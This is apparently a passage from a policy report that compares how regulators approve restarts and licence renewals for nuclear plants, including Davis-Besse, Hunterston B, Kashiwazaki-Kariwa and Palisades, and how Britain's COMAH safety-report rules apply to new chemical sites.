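| Palisades, Michigan | A plant in decommissioning was fit to operate again | Four and a half years by November 2026 | Owner |

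### After a planned outage

Condition 30 of the British site licence requires the licensee to shut a plant down whenever the plant's maintenance schedule calls for work that cannot be done while it is running. ONR may agree to a longer interval between shutdowns. It may also specify that the plant cannot restart without its consent, as it has for Britain's power reactors.

According to *LC30*, ONR's guide to the condition, ONR consents only when the licensee has satisfied both itself and ONR that the plant can start and run safely until the next periodic shutdown. The licensee therefore has to show that pipes, welds and other parts work today and predict how they will age over the coming period. If it cannot justify the full period, it can propose a shorter one.

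The licensee sends ONR its outage plan in advance, reviews its inspection results and presents them at a formal start-up meeting. Inspectors check that the licensee has sorted the unfinished work into jobs to complete before restart, jobs to cover in a report due about 28 days later, and jobs that can wait longer. As with the hold points at Darlington, some work may remain unfinished after restart.

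In the United States, the operating licence already allows the company to restart. The company needs NRC approval only if the NRC has imposed that requirement on the plant, for example through an order. The equipment listed in the plant's technical specifications must be working before the company moves the reactor from one operating state to the next. NRC inspectors check a sample of the outage work, and NRC procedure allows about 71 hours for this at a site with one reactor.

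The same evidence can therefore lead to different results. If an inspector is unsure about a repaired valve, a British reactor stays shut down until the licensee resolves the doubt, while an American reactor can start unless the valve breaches the licence or the NRC decides to intervene. The British rule also takes up ONR's time on many restarts that would have gone well anyway.

### Davis-Besse

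In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August the NRC required the owners of similar reactors to report on the condition of their nozzles. NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant inspected by the end of the year and drafted an order to shut it down. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its refuelling outage in the spring, and they settled on a shutdown on 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to limit the company's costs. He also found that it had informally come to demand something close to absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant.

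On 6 March 2002, workers found a cavity in the reactor's lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through small cracks in a nozzle for years and corroded the carbon steel, leaving little more than a thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure.

A week later the NRC sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter, which records commitments that a company has agreed to. The six commitments included finding the cause, checking the rest of the cooling system for the same damage, and getting the NRC's approval before restarting the plant.

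The NRC also moved the plant into its special oversight process, which it uses for plants that have shut down with serious problems when normal inspection is not enough. Under the current version of the process, described in the NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), a panel of managers from headquarters and the regional office writes a restart checklist and a document justifying each item. The head of the regional office approves the restart with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters. If the commissioners ordered the shutdown, they may have to approve the restart themselves.

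The Davis-Besse panel issued its checklist in August 2002 and revised it three times. The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) sets out the final version, which had about 30 items under seven headings. Some concerned equipment, such as the replacement lid that FirstEnergy had bought from a cancelled plant at Midland, Michigan. Others covered the company's programmes for finding and fixing faults, its management, and the accuracy of what it told the NRC.

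The long shutdown also revealed faults unrelated to the lid. FirstEnergy found that debris could damage the high-pressure pumps that inject emergency cooling water, and modified them. The NRC then reviewed the changes and the tests supporting them, and found several other problems that had affected safety systems.

The NRC allowed the restart without requiring FirstEnergy to answer every question. Its staff had no direct physical evidence of how the cavity had grown, so they could say only that the company's explanation was plausible. They accepted this because the company was replacing the lid. Inspectors still found weaknesses in the programme for correcting faults, which FirstEnergy promised to improve during the next operating cycle. A federal investigation of possible wrongdoing was still under way.

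FirstEnergy had hoped to restart the Davis-Besse reactor in April 2003, Nuclear Engineering International reported. By the end of September 2003 the company had spent $532 million on repairs and replacement power, according to Electricity Forum's *FirstEnergy eyes Davis-Besse plant restart soon*, or about $27 million for each month the reactor had been shut down. FirstEnergy asked the NRC for permission to restart in November, and the NRC approved on 8 March 2004. The NRC also ordered independent assessments every year for five years and another inspection of the cooling system partway through the next operating cycle.

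The plant started in mid-March and shut down again about a day later because valves had failed. Wenonah Hauter of the campaign group Public Citizen asked why nobody had found the fault earlier (Hauter (2004), in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*). Some valve faults show up only when there is steam in the pipes, so a long checklist could not replace a cautious startup. FirstEnergy repaired the valves, and the reactor reached criticality again on 26 March while NRC staff watched around the clock.

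### Hunterston B

The two reactors at Hunterston B had cores built from graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and control rods. Graphite shrinks and cracks after decades of radiation, and the bricks in this type of core cannot be replaced. Unlike FirstEnergy, which could buy a new lid, EDF had to show that its reactors could operate safely with the damage.

The important type of crack starts at the slots that lock the bricks together. Inspectors first saw it in reactor 4 in 2014, and by 2017 it had appeared in the main group of bricks in both reactors. If enough bricks cracked and moved, they might block a control rod or the flow of cooling gas. ONR required EDF to show that the core would still meet its safety requirements in normal operation, during faults and after an earthquake of a size expected once in 10,000 years.

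EDF took both reactors offline for inspections in 2018 and did not restart either that year. It used the inspection results and computer models to estimate how many more cracks would form. ONR then allowed a series of short runs, each ending when the reactor's total heat output since it first started reached a set limit.

| Permission | Reactor | Limit, in terawatt-days | Expected running time |
|---|---|---|---|
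| August 2019 | 4 | 16.025 | About four months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 | About six months |
| September 2020 | 4 | 16.25 | About six months |
| April 2021 | 3 | 16.7 | About six months |
| April 2021 | 4 | 16.52 | About six months |

The limit is on the total energy the reactor has produced, which suits graphite because its ageing depends on how much the reactor has run as well as on time. The last permission for reactor 3 added 0.275 terawatt-days, less than 2 per cent of its lifetime total.

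Reactor 3 had also reached the date of its periodic outage under condition 30. ONR agreed to postpone the outage by a year and recorded that EDF finished the work between February and April 2019. The routine maintenance was complete about 16 months before the reactor could restart. ONR assessed the graphite separately from the outage and needed both assessments before it could consent.

With short runs, EDF did not have to defend a forecast several years ahead, and ONR could check each forecast against the next inspection. Short runs also made each request look small. A regulator that has accepted one level of cracking may find it awkward to refuse slightly more, so the argument depends on a limit based on how the core behaves. EDF announced in August 2020 that it would begin decommissioning by January 2022, and ONR (2021) described the final permissions as covering the station's last period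 of operation. EDF shut the reactors permanently in November 2021 and January 2022.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan had 54 reactors when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, and its law required each one to stop for inspection about every 13 months. After the accident, reactors that stopped for inspection stayed shut because restarting had become difficult. The whole fleet eventually shut without the government having to order it, and Japan generated no nuclear power between September 2013 and August 2015.

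In 2012 Japan's parliament created an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Its new standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to existing plants as well as new ones. Owners had to reassess earthquakes and tsunamis, add backup power and prepare for a severe accident. The NRA reviews the basic design first, then the detailed construction plan and the plant's operating safety rules. It also inspects the finished work and the startup.

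Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which had run Fukushima Daiichi, applied to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa units 6 and 7 in September 2013. The NRA approved their basic design in December 2017. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures, and it lifted the ban at the end of 2023. Niigata's governor gave his consent, which custom requires, in November 2025.

After twelve years of review, Unit 6's equipment still needed testing because it had stood idle for so long. TEPCO postponed the restart from 20 to 21 January 2026 after finding that a setting error had stopped a control rod alarm from sounding, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). Another alarm went off while operators were withdrawing the rods, and they halted the reactor until 9 February. In March, a damaged earthing part triggered a third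 alarm and interrupted generation. Kyodo News' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan* reported that commercial operation began on 16 April, after the NRA's final checks and seven weeks later than planned.

In November 2026 TEPCO postponed the restart of Unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa by more than a year because work on an anti-terrorism facility had fallen behind, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). TEPCO had expected to restart the unit around 2030.

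In November 2024, the NRA rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga 2 on the west coast. Its standards prohibit placing important safety buildings above a fault that could move. The Japan Atomic Power Company, which applied in 2015, argued that a fault near the reactor was inactive and did not continue beneath it. The NRA found that the company could not rule out that the fault was active or that it ran beneath the reactor. It had earlier suspended the review because the company had rewritten descriptions of its drilling samples.

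The application to restart Tsuruga failed although nobody had proved that the fault there was active. The company had to show that it was not, and the geological evidence was uncertain. Davis-Besse was already running in late 2001, and the NRC let it operate for six and a half weeks past the date NRC staff wanted it shut down, because the evidence about its nozzles was uncertain.

Unit 6 was the fifteenth reactor to restart of the 33 that remained operable, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant*. That January the NRA also said it would pause its review of the Hamaoka plant because the owner, Chubu Electric, had falsified seismic data. When a regulator depends on the owner's evidence, faked data is reason enough to stop a review, whatever the true earthquake risk.

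### Palisades

Palisades, a pressurised water reactor on Lake Michigan, began commercial operation in 1971 and shut in May 2022. Its owner certified that it had permanently stopped operating and removed the fuel. Under US rules, the licence then no longer allowed anyone to run the reactor or put fuel in it. Holtec bought the plant to dismantle it, but soon decided to restart it.

A plant can stay shut down for years without losing its authority to operate. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama in 1985 and restarted it in 2007, never having certified permanent closure. Petitioners cited this case when they asked the NRC for rules on long shutdowns, arguing that existing regulation did not manage the risk of plants in this state.

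No US company had brought a reactor back from decommissioning, so the NRC had to work out how to handle a restart. It issued the first version of its restart inspection programme in spring 2024, almost two years after Holtec applied for federal money. Under the current version, the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program for Restart of Reactor Facilities* (2025), a restart panel keeps a list of issues to resolve before the plant returns to operating status. Inspectors sample the equipment and the programmes that the company has rebuilt, such as training and security, and the panel gives senior managers a written assessment of whether the plant is ready.

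In July 2025 the NRC granted Holtec a one-time exemption to withdraw the closure certifications and restored the operating provisions of the licence. This was the first time the agency had approved a return from decommissioning (NRC, 2026). Opponents argued that the exemption was illegal. In June 2026 a federal district judge dismissed their lawsuit because only an appeals court could hear it (Michigan Public, *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit to stop Palisades nuclear plant restart*, 2026), so the court did not decide whether the exemption was lawful.

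The approval came well before the plant was ready. Inspections had found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, which separate radioactive water from the steam sent to the turbine, and Holtec had to repair them. Fuel loading began in late August 2026, but a fuel assembly tipped about 30 degrees after workers placed it in the reactor. The damage prevented the normal machine from lifting it out.

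Holtec asked for an emergency licence change to use a specially built device, and wanted approval without a prior public hearing because a delay could affect the restart schedule. Residents asked for an independent review. The NRC approved the plan on 12 October, three weeks after Holtec announced the problem, according to WVPE's *Regulators approve plan to remove damaged fuel assembly at Palisades* (2026). NRC staff had considered the risks of an earthquake during the lift and a dropped canister. The recovery succeeded. When loading resumed, the NRC and Holtec were still investigating why the assembly had tipped.

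By 30 November all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the vessel was closed, but the Palisades reactor had not started. Holtec still had to finish testing, heat the cooling system and reach criticality, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The licence runs only until 2031, so Holtec will need a renewal to operate the reactor for the decades it has promised.

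Two other closed US plants are following Palisades. They are Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania, which shut in 2019 and has been renamed Crane by its owner, and Duane Arnold in Iowa, which shut in 2020. Larson (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* that all three are using the same federal approach. The owners of the two later plants can learn from Palisades' exemption and inspection programme, but each plant has its own worn parts, and Palisades' steam generator tubes show how much a company can discover after deciding to restart.

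### When a shutdown helps the regulator

When a reactor is off and needs permission to start, the regulator regains the leverage it had before the plant first ran. It can wait for better evidence, and its staff don't risk blame for shutting down a plant that turns out to be sound. Davis-Besse shows the difference. In 2001 the NRC gave FirstEnergy extra time to run the plant, but a few months later it would not let the plant restart until the company had worked through a long checklist. Much of the change is explained by the cavity found in the reactor vessel head, because the NRC then knew how badly the company's inspections had failed and had its own reputation to repair.

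A shutdown strengthens a regulator most when the concern is specific and the country can manage without the plant. ONR kept Hunterston B's reactor 3 shut down for nearly two and a half years over a question about graphite. The reactor was close to retirement, and the permission EDF sought would allow only about six months of generation.

Keeping a reactor shut down costs money, which puts pressure on the regulator to decide. TEPCO estimated that running one reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa could add 100 billion yen to its profits by replacing imported fuel, according to Soha's *Vận hành một lò phản ứng có thể tăng lợi nhuận*. When unit 6 restarted, the Japanese government stressed electricity supply, prices and carbon emissions. By June, Japan was also relying on the plant during a global oil crisis, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*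 (2026). A nuclear safety review does not weigh these effects of leaving reactors off against the risk of an accident. A government may reasonably want its regulator to work faster, provided that the government does not decide what counts as enough evidence.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has so far resisted political pressure in the cases where that pressure would matter most. It rejected the restart of Tsuruga 2 and paused its review of Hamaoka while ministers wanted more reactors running. It based those decisions on a written standard and on doubts about the owners' data, which are easier to defend than a general sense of unease.

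The government also has money at stake at Palisades. In March 2022, before Holtec had completed its purchase of the plant, the head of the Energy Department's loan office was encouraging the company to revive it, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*. Federal and state bodies later committed about $3.1 billion in loan guarantees and subsidies to the restart and to the cooperatives buying the plant's power. Holtec has a contract to sell electricity from March 2027.

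Energy Secretary Chris Wright toured the Palisades plant on 29 October 2026 and predicted that it would start in a few weeks, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). The same month, the NRC told Holtec that some purchasing and quality assurance staff hesitated to raise safety concerns through every available channel because they feared retaliation, according to UA.News' *US energy secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*. The NRC judged that the plant generally had a healthy climate for raising concerns. But these staff check that replacement parts are genuine and sound, and a regulator that samples the evidence depends on them to report problems in the rest.

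## Licences that expire and their renewal

Every commercial reactor licence in the United States has an end date, and the present licence for Palisades expires in 2031. The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to license a reactor for up to 40 years and to renew the licence. Congress modelled this on the Communications Act of 1934, under which radio stations held licences for several years and could renew them if they kept to their charters. According to the NRC, Congress chose 40 years because electricity customers typically paid off a power plant in that time. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Overview* also cites antitrust concerns. Neither reason concerns how long a reactor can run safely, though engineers may have designed some parts to last 40 years because of the licence term.

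The NRC no longer considers antitrust issues when it renews a licence. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not have to, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC* (1993). A congressional report had exempted applications to "extend or 'review' a license", and the judges decided that "review" was probably a misprint for "renew".

### How a US renewal works

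An owner may apply once its licence has 20 years or less to run. The new licence replaces the old one and covers the remaining years plus up to 20 more. The law sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a second one can take a reactor to 80 years. Opponents of early applications once petitioned the NRC to cut the window to 10 years, arguing that the rule predated large changes in plant ownership and NRC oversight, but the window stayed at 20 years.

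The safety review covers ageing, and the owner must show that it will manage the effects well enough for equipment to keep doing the job that the current licence assumes. The review mostly concerns long-lived parts that don't move, such as the reactor vessel, pipes, cables and concrete, because routine tests usually reveal a worn pump or motor. The NRC doesn't ask whether it would approve the same design today. It has published a catalogue of programmes for managing ageing that it considers adequate, and an owner that adopts them has less to prove.

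The environmental review combines a generic statement on effects common to all plants with a supplement for each site. This saves work, but an error in the generic statement affects every plant that relies on it. In February 2022 the NRC's commissioners ruled that the 2013 generic statement did not cover second renewals, which the agency had already granted to Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They shortened both plants' licences to the end of the first renewal, in the early 2030s, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*. The ruling also affected the reviews of four other plants, and the staff did not issue a corrected statement until August 2024. No reactor had to stop, because each had at least eight years left on its licence.

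People who live near a plant can request a hearing, but they must raise a specific issue within this narrow scope. The NRC's November 2026 rule on contested hearings generally puts renewals on the "focused" track, which normally accompanies a 12-month review, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A pending rule would also end the requirement to refer renewals to the NRC's independent expert committee, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports. A separate proposal would create new exemptions from environmental review for licence renewals and limit environmental challenges to radiological effects, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

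The most important rule for owners is "timely renewal". If an owner files a sufficient application at least five years before its licence expires, the old licence stays in force until the NRC makes a final decision, so the plant can keep operating even if the review runs past the expiry date.

The NRC exempted Diablo Canyon in California from the five-year deadline to preserve this protection. The plant's owner, PG&E, agreed in 2016 to retire the two reactors when their licences expired in 2024 and 2025, and withdrew its renewal application in 2018. In 2022 the state changed its mind and passed a law to keep the plant open until 2030, but by then PG&E had missed the deadline. The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* records that the agency granted the exemption in March 2023, and PG&E applied again that November. Unit 1 ran for 17 months past its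 original end date before the NRC renewed its licence in April 2026.

### A hundred renewals and no refusals

Diablo Canyon's two licences were the 99th and 100th reactor licences that the NRC (2026) had renewed. Nuclear News' *Hatch SLR approved by NRC in under 12 months* (2026) reported the second renewal of the two Hatch reactors in Georgia, which brought the number of reactors renewed twice to 25 by mid-June. The NRC's tables list no refusals and two withdrawals. PG&E withdrew in 2018, and the owner of Crystal River 3 in Florida withdrew in February 2013 and two weeks later closed the reactor, which had a damaged containment building.

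Review times have varied widely.

| Plant | Renewal | Application received | Licence renewed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | First | April 1998 | March 2000 | 23 |
| Indian Point, New York | First | April 2007 | September 2018 | 137 |
| Turkey Point, Florida | Second | January 2018 | December 2019 | 22 |
| Point Beach, Wisconsin | Second | November 2020 | September 2025 | 58 |
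| Robinson, South Carolina | Second | April 2025 | April 2026 | 13 |

In May 2026 the NRC announced that it had renewed 18 licences "in the past year alone", but its tables show 15 in the year to the announcement. Three weeks earlier the NRC (2026) had said that the same 18 renewals took 15 months. In May it also said that it had finished Robinson in under 12 months, counting from the day it accepted the application as complete enough to review. Counted from receipt of the application, as in the table, Robinson took almost 13 months, which is still by far the fastest of the second renewals completed by then.

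The NRC sped up its reviews deliberately. In December 2023 the commissioners told staff to return to 18-month reviews. The NRC's *License Renewal Progress* describes how staff began to vary the depth of each review, relying more on earlier reviews and on the industry's experience with ageing. In 2025 they started using artificial intelligence to streamline the written safety evaluation. Staff also want owners to space out their applications to one every three months. Nuclear News' *NRC accepts Ginna SLR application as Constellation seeks 20-year extension* (2026) reported that the agency expects nine more applications for second renewals in 2027, more than twice that rate.

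Nobody can yet tell whether the faster reviews are as good as the slower ones, because a missed ageing problem might not show up for a decade or more. St. Lucie in Florida gives some reason for concern. The NRC renewed the plant's licences in April 2026 before finishing a required consultation on endangered species, and added a condition that the owner must comply with whatever the consultation concludes. The first of the old licences to expire had nearly ten years left, so waiting would not have forced either reactor to shut down.

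### Renewals that went badly

At Indian Point, north of New York City, the licences of two reactors reached their end dates before the NRC had decided whether to renew them. New York State opposed the renewal before the NRC's hearing board. In 2010 the state also refused a water quality certificate that the owner, Entergy, needed under the federal Clean Water Act, because the plant's cooling intakes killed large numbers of fish. Unit 2's licence reached its end date in September 2013 and unit 3's in December 2015, but timely renewal allowed both reactors to keep running.

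In January 2017 Entergy agreed to close the Indian Point nuclear plant by 2021, and New York State dropped its objections to renewing the licences. Entergy gave low electricity prices as one reason for closing. The NRC renewed the licences in September 2018, more than 11 years after the application. The reactors shut in 2020 and 2021.

The state had more leverage than the NRC's expiry date gave anyone else, because it controlled a separate permission that the NRC could not waive. Renewal at Diablo Canyon also depended on separate permissions. The NRC finished its safety evaluation in June 2025 but had to wait until PG&E had certifications under the Clean Water Act and the Coastal Zone Management Act. The federal licences run to 2044 and 2045, but California's legislature must approve any operation beyond 2030, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves St. Lucie SLRs* (2026).

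Some owners close a plant before the regulator has to decide on renewal. Yankee Rowe, a small reactor in Massachusetts, started up in 1960, and the industry chose it as the model for the first renewals of pressurised water reactors. As NRC staff examined the plant, they began to doubt the condition of its steel vessel. Radiation makes steel brittle, and a rush of cold emergency water might crack a brittle vessel that is still under pressure. The owner could not easily inspect the vessel and did not know the exact composition of some welds. It shut the reactor in October 1991 and closed it permanently in February 1992, eight years before the licence expired, without applying for renewal.

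Yankee Rowe suggests that owners with weak cases may never be counted, so the absence of refusals is weaker evidence that the review is a rubber stamp. Financial pressure has probably closed more plants than the renewal review has. Ten of the 100 reactors with renewed licences later shut, though owners are trying to restart three of them. Kewaunee in Wisconsin closed in May 2013, two years after its renewal and before its original licence expired.

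### Countries with a ten-year review

Britain and France license reactors without an end date and require the owner to review safety every ten years. Canada and Finland license them for a fixed term and also require periodic reviews.

| Country | End date | What the review covers | What happens if the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 years, then up to 20 at a time | Ageing and environmental effects | Old licence continues if the owner applied in time |
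| Canada | Set by CNSC at each renewal | Whole plant and the operator's performance | Licence lapses unless CNSC extends it |
| Finland | Set by the government | Whole plant, including waste arrangements | Licence lapses |
| Britain | None | Whole plant against modern standards | Plant may continue unless ONR intervenes |
| France | None | Whole plant against modern standards | Plant may continue unless the regulator intervenes |

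In Britain, licence condition 15 requires the periodic review. The licensee compares its plant with current standards and must make any reasonably practicable improvements. If the result is unacceptable, ONR can order a shutdown or withhold its consent to restart after the next periodic outage.

France has used its reviews to obtain substantial upgrades. In 2021 ASN set the conditions under which EDF could run its 32 oldest reactors beyond their fourth ten-yearly review, which falls at about 40 years. EDF had to bring them closer to the standard of newer designs, for example by reducing the risk that a melted core would burn through the concrete floor beneath the vessel. The work takes years. Tricastin 1, the first reactor to go through this review, had its long inspection outage in 2019 and then ran for more than three years before ASN set its final conditions in 2023.

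Canadian renewals give the public a larger role. Residents, campaigners and Indigenous nations can address the commissioners directly, without first persuading a board that their objection is legally admissible. The hearing can also change the outcome. In 2015 OPG asked for a 13-year licence for Darlington, and CNSC granted one for ten years. CNSC also uses the licence to bind the operator to the improvements that its safety review identifies.

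Finland's government decides on operating licences after consulting STUK, local councils and the public. In February 2023 it allowed the two Loviisa reactors to run until the end of 2050. The first of their licences was not due to expire for almost another five years. Fortum must still carry out reviews every ten years, without which a term of that length would leave a large gap in scrutiny.

### What an expiry date adds

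An expiry date forces the owner to apply for renewal and gives the public a known opportunity to object. In Canada it also forces the regulator to decide before the licence expires. In the United States, under the timely renewal rule, if the owner applies on time the licence stays in force until the regulator decides, so the expiry date sets a deadline only for the application.

Expiry dates don't seem necessary for stopping a plant whose condition is in doubt. Trawsfynydd in Wales, much like Yankee Rowe, faced doubts about the toughness of its steel pressure vessels. Its licence had no end date, but its reactors stopped in 1991 and the owner closed the station in 1993. In both cases the regulator asked for evidence that the owner found difficult or expensive to provide.

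The scope of the review matters more for upgrades. In a first US renewal, the environmental review covers whether extra protection against severe accidents would be worth its cost, but the NRC will not require an improvement as part of the renewal unless it concerns ageing. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's generic treatment of severe accidents in renewals (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). Most major US upgrades therefore come through orders that apply to every reactor at once, whatever its licence date, like those after Fukushima. The NRC usually issues such orders only after something has gone wrong.

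The case for an upgrade also depends on how long the plant has left to run. The £1 million relief system in the earlier ALARP example would prevent £400,000 of harm over the plant's life. If the plant had only half that time left, the benefit would fall to about £200,000, and the owner would have a much stronger argument for leaving the system out. A long extension ought to justify more improvements, provided that reviewers consider them.

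### The proposal for 40-year renewals

The NRC's overhaul of its reactor rules, proposed in July 2026, would let a renewed licence run for up to 40 years. A plant that has already reached 60 could then operate for up to 100 years in total, as the chairman, Ho Nieh, pointed out in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The proposal would also end the 20-year limit on how early an owner may apply, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In August, NRC staff said they still aimed to finish reviews in a year and expected to publish the final rule in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

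The NRC argues that the 40-year limit never had a safety basis and that owners are finding and fixing ageing problems in time. It also points out that most US reactors are already running beyond 40 years under approved ageing programmes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That is good evidence about the fifth and sixth decades of operation but little evidence about the ninth, because no US reactor will reach 60 until 2029. Without a limit on early applications, an owner could seek renewal while its plant was still fairly new and had produced little evidence of how it was ageing.

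If a plant had a 40-year renewal, the NRC could still inspect it and order changes or a shutdown. But until the term was nearly over, the owner would not have to make a fresh case for its ageing programmes, and neighbours would not get another renewal hearing. Over the same 40 years, a French or British owner would have to complete about four full safety reviews.

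## Safety reports before building or starting a chemical plant

The operator of a large chemical site in Britain must send the regulator a safety report and wait for the regulator's conclusions before building, and again before starting up. Chemical plants do not receive an operating licence. The requirement for safety reports comes from *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH), which Britain wrote to implement the European Union's third Seveso directive and kept after leaving the EU. HSE and the environmental regulator for England, Scotland or Wales enforce the regulations jointly as the "competent authority".

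A site's duties depend on whether it falls into the lower or upper tier, which is set by how much of each dangerous substance it holds or expects to hold. Only upper-tier sites need a safety report. For anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas used to make fertiliser and in large refrigeration plants, the lower tier starts at 50 tonnes and the upper tier at 200. For hydrogen, the figures are 5 and 50 tonnes.

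A site can fall into the upper tier even if each substance is below its threshold. HSE's *FAQs by Regulation* explains that the company must divide each quantity by its threshold and add up the fractions for substances with the same kind of hazard. For example, a site with 150 tonnes of ammonia and 15 tonnes of hydrogen, both flammable gases, is in the upper tier because 150/200 + 15/50 = 1.05, which is more than 1.

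### Conclusions instead of a licence

Under regulation 9, the operator of a new upper-tier site must submit one safety report a "reasonable period" before construction and another before operation. The operator may not start either stage until it has received the authority's conclusions, and starting early is an offence. The later report need not repeat information that is still valid.

The regulation does not require the conclusions to be favourable. On a literal reading, an operator could receive highly critical conclusions and lawfully start building the next day. That would be foolish, because the authority could stop the finished plant from operating. The authority does not license the plant, and the operator still has to take "all measures necessary" to prevent a major accident. Offshore operators, by contrast, need the regulators to accept their safety case.

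Ireland applies the same directive more like a licensing system. The Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) states that an operator cannot begin until the authority has issued a "positive conclusion and permission".

Britain's previous rules, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999*, already barred both construction and operation until the operator had the regulator's conclusions on its safety report. They allowed the first report to cover only design and construction, and to omit anything the operator could not reasonably know yet. The 2015 version dropped these allowances and, as written, requires the full contents every time. No company can comply literally, because it would have to show before construction that its emergency plan was ready, although the plan is not due until shortly before operation.

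The 2015 version also added a bar on changes to the site's inventory, meaning its stock of dangerous substances. The bar covers only a "new establishment", but that term includes a site whose own changes bring it under COMAH or move it between tiers. A company that expands its ammonia store from 150 tonnes to 250 must therefore send a report and wait.

A site that already held 600 tonnes in June 2015, when the regulations took effect, can grow to 900 tonnes without changing tier. If the change could have significant consequences for major accidents, the operator must revise its report and submit it before making the change, but regulation 10, which covers revisions, does not require the operator to wait for an answer. The wording is less clear for a site built after 2015 that later expands within its tier, because that site also meets the definition of "new".

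Some sites come under the rules only because the authorities have reclassified a substance. Their operators get two years to send a safety report and can keep the site running in the meantime. HSE's reason is that the change was outside the operator's control.

### What each report can contain

HSE accepts that a company knows less before construction. HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment* tells assessors to concentrate at that stage on the conceptual design, the possible accidents and the technical measures to prevent leaks. The company should also give the specifications for major equipment and the engineering codes it will follow. Layout matters most in the pre-construction report. Assessors look at the distance between vessels, where fragments would fly if one burst, and whether cranes would have to lift loads over equipment in use.

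The report before operation adds the results of detailed engineering and any significant changes to the design. It should also describe how the company will control the dangers of commissioning and, on large projects, how it will deal with "snags", the minor faults that remain when the builders hand over the plant. HSE's example is unpainted pipework, which seems trivial at handover but can corrode later. A company that builds in phases over several years, as with underground gas storage, can send its reports in instalments.

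In *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports*, Britton (2003), an HSE official, wrote that the competent authority had initially returned up to 30 per cent of the first COMAH reports for more work. Many operators had described their equipment and asserted that it was enough, without linking each measure to an accident it would prevent. Britton stressed that this did not mean 30 per cent of the sites were unsafe. He suggested that operators explain what more they could do and why they were not doing it.

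Those reports came mostly from sites that were already running and could keep running during a rewrite. A new site would lose construction time while it rewrote its report.

### How long the review takes

British law requires the authority to respond within a "reasonable period" but sets no number of months, and the operator must wait until it does. HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a guide from before the 2015 regulations, promised an answer on revised reports within four months, or six if the changes were more significant. The authority probably needs at least six months for a report on an entirely new plant.

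In Ireland, the Health and Safety Authority's *COMAH Document Submission and Review Timelines* requires operators to submit the safety report at least four months before construction, operation or an inventory change, and the authority has four months to respond. If it finds gaps, the operator gets one chance to fill them, normally within a month, and the authority then has two more months to decide. One round of questions can therefore extend the review from four months to seven, so an operator that files on the last permitted day leaves no time for questions. If the authority rejects the report, the process starts again.

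### The power to prohibit operation

The authority must prohibit the operation of any plant whose measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient". It may also prohibit operation if the operator has failed to send in a required document on time. A prohibition notice can cover a single tank or a whole site, in either tier. The operator can appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it.

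The power in regulation 23 covers operation but not construction. If the authority thinks a proposed layout is seriously deficient, it can say so in its conclusions, but it cannot use this power to stop the building work. A company that ignored those conclusions could finish a plant that the authority would then have to keep shut.

HSE's manual for mechanical assessors gives examples of serious deficiencies, such as having no programme for inspecting the equipment that holds dangerous substances. A company can set up an inspection programme before it starts the plant. Moving a badly placed tank is much harder, so assessors have to find that problem in the review before construction.

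### A new ammonia store, from design to first filling

Suppose a company wants to store 600 tonnes of ammonia on a new site. It could keep the ammonia as a liquid at about −33°C in one large tank at close to atmospheric pressure, or at ordinary temperatures in several pressurised vessels. If a pressurised vessel burst at 20°C, nearly a fifth of the liquid would turn to gas at once and carry droplets with it. Leaked cold ammonia would boil off more slowly, but the refrigeration has to keep working, and the single tank would hold the whole stock.

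The company should also ask whether it needs 600 tonnes. With 190 tonnes and no other dangerous substances, it would not need a safety report, though it might need more road tankers. Britton pointed out that frequent deliveries can transfer risk to people along the route, and that an operator has to count only the part of this risk that it controls.

The timetable below is illustrative. It assumes that each review takes six months and that nobody raises a serious objection.

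| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Compare sites, quantities and types of storage |
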